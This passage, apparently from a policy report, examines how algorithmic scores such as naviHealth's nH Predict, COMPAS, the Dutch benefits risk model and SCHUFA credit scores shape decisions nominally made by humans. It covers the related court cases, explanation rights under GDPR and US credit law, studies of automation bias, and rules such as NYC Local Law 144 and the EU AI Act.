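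The word "alone" is open to interpretation, because a doctor can cite the prediction along with something from the patient's file. Ross and Herman, who investigated naviHealth for the health news site STAT, found an example in the records of a patient named Walter. The tool had predicted that she would stay 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and two days later her insurer refused further payment.

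Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, so her case doesn't show how naviHealth's doctors treated UnitedHealth's own members. The naviHealth doctor also gave a medical reason, and the records don't show whether the doctor would have reached the same conclusion without the estimate. But the doctor did use the estimate when arguing that her coverage should end.

### Targets for staff

In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the tool predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The report, which relies on internal documents that STAT obtained, also describes discipline or dismissal for staff who missed the target. One former employee, Lynch, told STAT that naviHealth fired her both for missing it and for falling behind with her paperwork.

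UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph that alleges the targets and punishments, without specifying which part is false. The documents are good evidence that the targets existed, but weaker evidence of how strictly managers enforced them. No court has yet decided either point.

Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary of its own series, describes the target as an overall one, which would let a coordinator balance a long stay against a short one. A target for each patient would have left almost no discretion, since 1% of 16.6 days is about four hours. For example, a coordinator might have 20 patients whose predicted stays average 17 days, or 340 days in total. Under an overall target, a 3% margin would give her about ten extra days to share among them, and a 1% margin would give her three and a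 half. If one patient broke a hip and needed ten more days, she could accommodate him with the 3% margin. With the 1% margin, she would have to send other patients home earlier than predicted or miss the target.

The coordinator can't refuse coverage, but she can decline to approve a longer stay and refer the case to a doctor. Suppose coordinators without a target refer 20 of every 100 patients, and the doctor ends coverage for 12 of them. With a target they refer 50, and the doctor, applying the same standard, ends coverage for half of the additional 30. The target has raised the number of patients who lose coverage from 12 to 27, even though a doctor is named on every refusal and may never have seen a prediction. Some of the extra 15 may no longer have qualified for coverage, so the example shows how a target can change outcomes but doesn't show that the new outcomes are wrong.

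In this way, a management target can turn an estimate into a rule while the records still show a human decision. The coordinators could have decided otherwise, as the advisory argument requires, but if STAT's reporting is right, doing so too often put their jobs at risk. This pressure is also cruder than the penalty McLaughlin and Spiess describe. Their penalty applies only when an override turns out badly, while a length-of-stay target counts every extra day against the coordinator, including days the patient plainly needed.

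A target also makes the tool look accurate. If actual stays are within 1% of the predictions, managers could conclude that nH Predict forecasts recovery very well, when their staff may have made its forecasts come true. The 2023 rule offers limited protection against this, because the target doesn't appear in any patient's file. A regulator who checked files one at a time could find a medical reason for every refusal and never learn why the coordinator had referred so many patients.

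In October 2024, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee published a report on its investigation into how Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after hospital stays. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites the report as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the patients' account but can't establish how much the tool contributed, because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time, and its staff and procedures alone could have raised the rate. A higher rate also doesn't show that the additional refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted private plans to control Medicare's costs, partly by reducing unnecessary care.

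### What a 90% reversal rate can prove

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, which is the best-known number in the case. They base it on a claim that the insurer itself or an administrative law judge reverses more than 90% of denials. They make this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but can't yet prove.

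The denominator must be appealed denials, since a denial is reversed only on appeal. The complaint also estimates that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, then of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. We couldn't infer from those 18 whether the other 9,980 denials were nearly all wrong or nearly all right.

Appealed cases probably aren't typical. A family is more likely to appeal if the refusal looks clearly mistaken and the patient's doctor supports them, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate for all denials. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill or confused to appeal. The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the late stages of appeal to stop them going further. A denial reversed for that reason would count towards the 90% even if the denial was correct.

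Neither figure is clearly about UnitedHealth's Medicare patients. The 0.2% comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. UnitedHealth responds that the 90% appears to describe Medicare Advantage insurers in general. The complaint also cites a reversal rate of over 80% for care refused in advance, but UnitedHealth denies that this is true of its own decisions.

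Even an accurate reversal rate for UnitedHealth's denials would not measure how often nH Predict is wrong. An appeal decides whether the patient qualified for coverage on a particular day, while the tool predicts how long a stay will last. If doctors decide without the tool, their reversed denials are their own mistakes. To estimate how often the insurer is wrong, independent doctors could review a random sample of all its denials, including those never appealed.

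### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealth plan, was hospitalized in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. He was having physical therapy in early July, and the insurer later stopped covering his care. Appeals on his behalf failed to restore the coverage. UnitedHealth accepts most of this but denies that nH Predict decided when his coverage would end. Lokken has since died, and his estate is the lead plaintiff in the case, which began in November 2023.

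Patients normally have to complete a four-stage appeal process before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process. Tunheim had to assume at that point in the case that the allegations were true, which would mean hardly anyone could finish the process.

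He dismissed five of their seven claims, including negligence and unfair insurance practices, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those subjects. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. Tunheim could ask whether the company had kept that promise without asking whether Medicare entitled anyone to more days in a nursing home.

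SCHUFA and Workday defend themselves by claiming that a person decides. UnitedHealth had also promised this to its customers, so they can sue if it isn't true. This protection is rather accidental, since an insurer whose documents made no promise about who decides might have escaped the contract claim.

The wording may matter a great deal if the case goes to trial. Coordinators are clinicians and medical directors are doctors, so UnitedHealth can argue that it kept the promise whenever one of them made the decision, regardless of their targets. But UnitedHealth also promised in the same sentence that staff would base their decisions on "the appropriateness of care and service and existence of coverage". A nurse who makes a decision to meet a target has arguably not based it on the appropriateness of care, even though she made it herself.

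UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the exchange of evidence at first to whether the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage to the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025, partly to avoid delay and duplication, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports. In her March 2026 order, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which documents the patients could have.

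| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Money | Savings it expected in post-acute care from buying naviHealth | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
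| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Individual decisions | Names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | Names for the rest of the proposed class |

Elkins said that whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions was a question for later in the case. The staff records could help answer it. If the target did tighten from 3% to 1%, the patients' experts could compare stays before and after the change. If stays suddenly moved closer to the predictions and the tool had not improved, that would be strong evidence that the target was determining when patients left. The source code could not show this, although a patient might need the code to find out why the tool predicted that she would need 17 days of care.

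By the summer of 2026, the two sides were arguing about whether the patients could claim back part of their premiums. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that they can, because they paid for reviews by clinicians and allegedly got nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed it on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

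The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. If the patients claimed overpaid premiums, they would not have to prove how many days of care each should have had. But their proposed class includes only people who lost benefits because of nH Predict, so they still need a way to distinguish those people from patients whose coverage would have ended on the same day without it.

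## Scores that could not be explained to the people they affected

People can fail to get an explanation of a score for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. One reason is secrecy. UnitedHealth, for example, may withhold the rules and source code of nH Predict.

A company may know how its score works but refuse to say because it regards the method as a trade secret, as SCHUFA did when OQ asked. Or a model may combine so many facts in so many ways that even its developers can't briefly say why a person got a particular result. Sometimes an explanation exists but never reaches the official who deals with the person, as with the Kentucky judges who heard only the word "moderate". And sometimes nobody recorded the information. If a bank keeps no note of how a loan officer used a score, a court can't order it to hand one over.

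A court can order disclosure of how a secret score works, at least in part. Complexity is harder to fix, because the developer needs either a simpler model or a reliable way to work out which facts affected the score. An agency can often help its reviewers just by changing what their screens show. It can also start keeping records at any time, but that doesn't help people it has already refused.

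### What Eric Loomis could check

The best-known case about a secret score is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a report on his background, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS used his criminal file and an interview to score his risk from 1 to 10, and gave him high scores for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently.

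The background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor told the judge to take them into account anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and his risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because he could not challenge a score whose method was secret.

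Northpointe did not disclose how COMPAS weighed each fact. Loomis could see 21 of the questions behind his scores, with the answers. The answers recorded, for example, that police had arrested him 12 times and that he had gone back into custody at least five times while on parole. If one of those arrests had been someone else's, he could have pointed out the mistake, but neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether correcting it would have lowered his score.

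The secrecy affected the state as well. Loomis argued that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state's lawyers replied that COMPAS assessed men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The judges never found out who was right, but they approved the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate. An expert witness for Loomis said that a sentencing court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

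If two findings about COMPAS are right, Northpointe could probably have explained Loomis's scores in a page or two. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found something close to a simple weighted sum. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the Wisconsin judges, cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted as well as COMPAS did.

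Four years after choosing COMPAS for its corrections staff, Wisconsin had still not completed a study of how well it predicted reoffending among the state's own offenders. New York had checked this for its own offenders and found the results satisfactory. California had published one study that advised against using COMPAS for individuals and a later one that called it reliable but not perfect. Without a Wisconsin study, nobody could have told Loomis how often a high score was right in that state, even if Northpointe had published every weight.

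### Why the court allowed it

All the judges agreed that the sentence should stand. Earlier rulings had given defendants the right to see the information a judge uses to sentence them, but the court thought Loomis's position was different because he and the judge had the same copy of the report. He could check the answers and argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong. The court also worried about the alternative, observing that judges and corrections officers had often made decisions about treatment and supervision by intuition or standard practice, without any tested facts.

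COMPAS added a conclusion about the defendant to the file without any reasons that a higher court could examine. A judge's hunch about a defendant has no published weights either, but the judge has to state reasons for the sentence, and a higher court can examine those.

The court set three limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge also may not treat them as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Finally, the judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own.

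These limits are hard to apply to someone like Loomis. The court lets a judge use a score as one factor in deciding whether a defendant can safely live in the community, but not in deciding whether to send him to prison. Loomis faced either prison or probation, so the first decision largely settled the second. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, which says that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. The difference lies in the judge's state of mind, and the main evidence of that is what the judge says.

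The judge in Loomis's case said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. He may well have been right, given Loomis's record, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But the judge had sentenced Loomis with the scores in front of him, so he could only estimate what he would have done without them.

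### Whether warnings can replace reasons

The court also required a written warning in every background report that includes COMPAS scores. The warning must tell the judge that:

- the developer has refused to reveal how COMPAS weighs facts or calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
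- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it for Wisconsin;
- its developers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Some of the information in the warnings is more useful than an explanation of the score would be, because a judge who knew every weight in the formula might still assume that someone had tested it in Wisconsin. The court also said that officials should update the warnings as new evidence appears.

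Every defendant with a COMPAS score gets the same warnings. Two men might both score 8, one because of a violent offence last year and the other because of several arrests in his teens, twenty years ago. A judge who knew these reasons could treat the second score with more suspicion. The warnings give her the same grounds for doubting both, so she can either trust both less or trust them as much as before. If she trusts both less, she loses some of the benefit of the accurate one.

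Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff to use their professional judgment and expected them to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Its only guidance on recognising those cases was that they would involve circumstances to which the tool was not sensitive. Staff who don't know which circumstances the tool already counts may count the same one twice. For instance, an officer might treat a man's youth as a reason for concern when the tool has already raised his score for it.

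General warnings may also change little, as Skitka found with the word "Verify". The Loomis ruling didn't require evidence that its own warnings work. The judge who sentenced Loomis hadn't seen most of those warnings, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court still upheld the sentence.

Abrahamson wanted judges to go further and discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. She admitted that the Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS. Its members repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on COMPAS's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake, writing that "the court needed all the help it could get". Northpointe's brief would have been self-interested, and the company might still have kept the weights secret, but the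 judges could have asked the company questions that the lawyers couldn't answer.

The vendor, later renamed equivant, announced the result under the title *Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*. Its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* does quote the condition that judges must use the tool properly.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, and for several years it used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the model scored applications automatically and that staff then reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. The staff themselves did not know why an application had scored highly. Among other things, the model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the regulator found unlawful and discriminatory.

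Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed a flagged application received no information about why the model had given it a high score. An official in that position knows that something about the family is supposed to be suspicious, but not whether it is a missing invoice, a high claim or a foreign passport, so she can't dismiss a bad reason. She may also search the file until she finds some fault, and most families' paperwork has one. Amnesty describes the model as self-learning, so its scores may also have been hard to explain, but a list of the facts that had raised each score would have shown any official who read it that the model used nationality.

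After a check, the outcome for families depended mostly on the law and how officials and courts applied it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs. If a mother had received €10,000 in benefit but couldn't prove she had paid her own share of €500, the authority could reclaim the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and usually refused to let them repay in affordable instalments. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and some lost their homes or jobs.

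In some of the worst cases, people chose the suspects without using a score and assumed they were guilty. A special anti-fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and treated all their customers as suspects. The National Ombudsman criticised one such investigation in 2017, after the authority had stopped the benefits of 232 families who used an agency in Eindhoven. An official advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded in 2019 that the authority had shown institutional bias against the parents in that case.

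The model influenced which families were checked. If the authority had picked the same number of families at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined many of them, but the burden would not have fallen more heavily on people without Dutch nationality. With a milder law, a discriminatory model would still have led to unfair and unpleasant checks, but far fewer families would have ended up in debt for years. Blaming the whole scandal on an algorithm therefore understates the responsibility of the legislators and judges.

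The Dutch parliament's committee of inquiry blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts in its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). The government resigned in January 2021. That month the public prosecutor decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, but taxpayers bore the cost because the tax authority is part of the state.

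When parents asked for their files in 2019, officials blacked out most of the text before sending them. Many parents could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong, so they could not send the receipt or correct the form that might have settled the matter.

### What European law requires an explanation to contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and told her it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The main European ruling on this subject, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what she could demand instead.

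The GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court held that this entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data to reach the result, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. The Court reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for them.

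The Court ruled that a company can't just send the formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people would not understand either. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that its model is too complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might have told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer.

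An explanation of this kind is short and the customer can use it, but it may leave out a lot. Usually any of several differences would have changed the result, and the company chooses which to mention. If CK would also have passed by living in a different district, she would want to know that, but the company might prefer to talk about the two years. She also can't check whether what the company tells her is true.

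The Austrian judges had worried about this because Dun & Bradstreet's first answer seemed to contradict its own assessment. The expert they appointed wanted CK to have the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year calculated under the same rule, which would have let her test the explanation herself. The Court of Justice did not give her such a broad right, but it held that she could see the profile the phone company had received, and that the agency had to explain why that profile differed from the one it sent her.

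If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a country can't settle the question in advance. Loomis had no equivalent procedure, and no Wisconsin judge examined COMPAS's weights in private to decide whether his lawyer should see them.

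This arrangement depends on an authority that is willing to examine what the company withholds. In Germany, Hesse's data protection commissioner decided in 2020 that SCHUFA had told OQ enough, and accepted the company's claim that revealing the weights would harm its business.

### OQ's case returns to Wiesbaden

The administrative court in Wiesbaden overturned that decision in late 2025. It was ruling on OQ's own case. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), a chamber of commerce bulletin that summarises the court's press release, gives the docket number as 6 K 788/20.WI. JD Supra, a website for legal commentary, gave the same number in 2021 for the case that the Wiesbaden judges had referred to Luxembourg. The score of 85.96% and the dates of the complaint also match. (The trade publication PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November. IHK Saarland gives 19 December, which is also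 the date of the press release.)

OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018, according to PPC Land. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her, and she had kept up her mortgage. It nevertheless gave the bank a score of 85.96%, which meant a "significantly increased to high risk", though someone who heard only the number might have thought it was good. The score came from a scorecard that SCHUFA had made for TeamBank's loans, whose borrowers default more often than ordinary bank customers.

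SCHUFA offered that last fact as part of its explanation. It helps to explain why TeamBank's applicants get low scores in general, but OQ wanted to know why she had got one, and the court agreed that she was entitled to an explanation of her own score. IHK Saarland reports that SCHUFA does not have to disclose its algorithm, but it must explain how it used her data in her particular case, and abstract or general information is not enough.

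According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must say which kinds of data it used and why they help predict whether someone will repay. It must rank them by their effect on OQ's score, starting with the largest, and tell her whether her neighbourhood played a part. It must explain how changes in the data would have changed the result, and why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep the exact weights, the formulas and the make-up of its comparison groups secret.

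In April 2025 SCHUFA had announced its new score with published points, which made its claim to secrecy harder to defend. The judges saw no good reason for it to keep hiding how it had treated OQ in 2018. The ruling is therefore a weaker guide to cases involving companies that have no plans to publish anything.

TeamBank argued that the score was only one of many factors it considered, along with income and existing debts. The court still found that the bank relied on the score enough for the right to an explanation to apply. TeamBank requested a score for every application, and the score affected its process at several stages. Like the CJEU's earlier judgment, this finding doesn't show that OQ would have got the loan without the score.

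OQ won an order against the data protection commissioner, who must now make SCHUFA improve its answer but can choose how. The court also gave permission to appeal. More than seven years had passed since TeamBank refused the loan, and the court did not give her the €5,000 or find that the score was wrong.

Other German courts have set different limits on trade secrecy. In April 2025, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, held that a company could treat a scoring algorithm as a business secret. Later that month, LG Bayreuth held that secrecy did not stop a customer from learning how much weight each piece of data had carried. These rulings may be compatible if a company can state the weights in one person's case without revealing the whole algorithm, but answering enough such requests would reveal much of its method. Berliner Zeitung reports that the 2023 SCHUFA replies that the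 Federal Court of Justice considered inadequate contained a table of scores, rating levels and probabilities, and referred people to SCHUFA's website for the rest.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. It expressly bars lenders from saying only that the applicant didn't meet their internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

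The official commentary on the regulation says that one way to find the reasons behind a points-based score is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. If those people average 50 points for payment record and 40 for length of credit history, an applicant with 45 and 10 is 5 points short on the first and 30 short on the second, so the lender should list the length of her credit history first. A complex model may have no separate points to compare. The lender then has to estimate how much each fact contributed, and different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

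In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders can't use a model so complex that they are unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it added that ticking the nearest item on its sample form is not enough if the item doesn't reflect the real reason. Circulars are only guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them, as it withdrew its guidance on hiring scores. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because the Act and the regulation require it.

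The American duty is easier for applicants to rely on than the European one because it applies to every refusal, so they don't have to prove that a score played a determining role. It also falls on the lender, which knows both the score and its own cut-off. In Europe, OQ spent years trying to get an explanation from a company other than the lender that had refused her.

The reasons American lenders give can be uninformative, though. The commentary suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice may list "length of residence" without stating whether she has lived at her address too briefly or how long would be enough. The Wiesbaden court expects more. An ideal rule would probably combine the two approaches, giving everyone who is refused a short list of reasons and anyone who asks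 a fuller explanation.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Many proposals assume that officials would reject more bad scores if they could see the reasons. Jabbour and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians read some cases without AI and others with a model's predictions. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

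| | Diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Accurate AI, no explanation | 75.9% |
| Accurate AI with explanation | 77.5% |
| Biased AI, no explanation | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with explanation | 64.0% |

The researchers had built the biased models to make a consistent mistake, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The highlighted images often marked areas unrelated to the disease, which should have alerted clinicians to the mistake. Clinicians who saw them were only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and were still much less accurate than they had been without AI. Most had not known that an AI model could be biased in this way. A highlighted X-ray also shows which areas a model used but not how they affected its prediction, so a clearer explanation might have worked better.

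Written explanations have a different weakness, because they can persuade people to rely on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people received a language model's answers to factual questions. They relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources and contradictions within an explanation helped people notice mistakes and rely less on wrong answers.

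*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) found a benefit under similar conditions. People solved mazes with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made them less likely to accept a wrong answer when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

People can usually check only part of the explanation for a risk score. If a loan officer sees that an applicant scored badly because of three missed payments, she can check his file and find that two of them belong to his father, who has the same name. But she can't tell from that file alone whether the model gives missed payments too much weight.

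## Laws that try to say when advice counts as a decision

OQ waited more than seven years for a court to rule that she was entitled to an explanation of her SCHUFA score, and Workday still doesn't know whether it counts as its customers' agent. Organisations that use scores need to know their duties sooner, so several governments have tried to define in advance how much a score must contribute to a decision before the law applies.

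### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on hiring software is one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, allows an employer to use such software only if an auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified applicants.

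The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and "is used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the words quoted by Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023). In ordinary English, a score substantially assists a recruiter if it helps her a good deal in choosing whom to interview. But the department that enforces the law gave the phrase a narrower meaning. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer needs an audit only if it does at least one of these things:

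- it relies on the score alone and considers nothing else;
- it gives the score more weight than any other criterion;
- it uses the score to overrule a conclusion that someone reached from other factors.

The second condition depends on how the employer counts its criteria. Suppose an applicant's total combines a software score (40%), an interview mark (45%) and references (15%). The interview outweighs the score, so the software falls outside the rules. If the employer instead splits the interview into three marks worth 15% each, the score becomes the heaviest criterion and the rules apply, even though every applicant's total may be the same.

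A score can also matter more than its official weight suggests. Suppose the software score and the interview mark each count for half. The software gives applicants anything from 20 to 95 points, while the interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 75. Software scores can then change an applicant's average by up to 37.5 points, but interview marks rarely change it by more than 2.5, so the software largely determines the ranking. The employer probably still doesn't need an audit, because the weights are equal.

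The rules do cover some advice early in the process. In one of the department's examples, an employer uses software to screen CVs and schedule interviews, and needs an audit even though the software does not make the final hiring decision. It is less clear whether the rules cover a recruiter who reads applications in order of score and stops after 60, because they do not mention reading order. The better view is that the software screened out the applicants whose applications she never read, since the score alone determined who they were, but the employer could argue that it didn't screen anyone out.

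The department changed the definition during drafting "to ensure greater focus", after comments from employers, software developers and advocacy groups. Alexandra Givens, who led the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, told the New York Times in 2023 that the rules leave out the main way employers use such software, because a hiring manager nearly always makes the final choice.

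Even a completed audit may have little effect, because the law sets no result at which an employer must stop using the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the percentage of that group the software selected by the percentage selected from the most successful group. In one of the department's examples, software selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. In another, about a score for "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. A ratio that low would be useful to anyone suing for discrimination. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

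### What the missing audits mean

An employer that decides its software falls outside the rules doesn't have to tell anyone. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not use scoring software, may use it in a way the rules don't cover, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers did not count a missing report as a violation. Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Most of the software may meet that standard, but employers with worse results also had more reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

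The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These are only *possible* violations because the lack of an audit report on a company's website doesn't show that the law covers its software.

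According to the Comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, also describes inconsistent handling of complaints and reports that the city agreed to most of the recommendations. Better handling of complaints will help applicants who suspect that software scored them, but many applicants don't know that it did, because the employers most likely to be breaking the law are the ones that haven't told them.

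### One recruiter under different laws

In this example, a recruiter sees a software score beside each application. She understands what the score means, reads every application, is free to reject the software's advice, and agrees with it in 95 cases out of 100. Her employer's duties depend on where she works. The last row of the table uses a doctor as the example instead.

| Law | What triggers or removes the duties | Is this score covered? |
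|---|---|---|
| New York City | Score is the only or heaviest factor, or overrules other conclusions | Only if it meets one of those conditions |
| EU AI Act | Listed use; exemption for systems without material influence, but never for profiling | Yes |
| UK, 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement | Probably not |
| California, 2024 draft | Score is a key factor in a human decision | Yes, if it is a key factor |
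| California, final rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | No |
| Colorado, 2024 Act (repealed) | Score assists the decision and could alter the outcome | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 Act | Score is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Probably |
| US clinical software | Exemption if, among other conditions, a doctor can review the basis for the advice | Not if the exemption applies |

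Sensibly, none of these laws uses the agreement rate as its test.

### The European Union's rule on profiling

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must be meant to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or perform a preparatory task.

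A vendor could describe almost any score as preparation for someone else's decision. In September 2023, while the EU AI Act was under negotiation, more than 100 civil society organisations objected that developers would be able to exempt themselves from the high-risk rules. The final text prevents this for most scores, because a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. Hiring is a listed use, and predicting how well an applicant will do a job is profiling. A recruiter's scoring software is therefore high-risk even if she ignores its scores, and even if the vendor argues that it only advises her.

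Developers still judge first whether their system is exempt, and they must document that judgment if they think it is. Software that sorts incoming documents by type or spots duplicates might be exempt, but a score that predicts something about a person in one of the listed areas should not be.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, reject it, and remain aware of automation bias. The requirement about bias applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so the legislators clearly didn't regard advice as harmless. But Skitka's experiment with trained crews suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent that bias.

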